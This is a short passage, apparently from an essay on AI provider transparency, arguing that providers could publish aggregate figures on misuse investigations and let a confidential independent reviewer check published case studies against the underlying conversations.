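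None of these reasons would prevent a provider from publishing how many cases it investigated, how many began with tips, and how many suspicions turned out to be wrong. Those figures would reveal little about any user or detection method. A provider could also let an independent reviewer, bound by a confidentiality agreement, compare a sample of case studies with the underlying conversations. The reviewer could confirm that the prompts existed and matched the published posts. Attribution would be harder to check because it often depends on judgment as well as records, and the provider would still choose which cases to write up.
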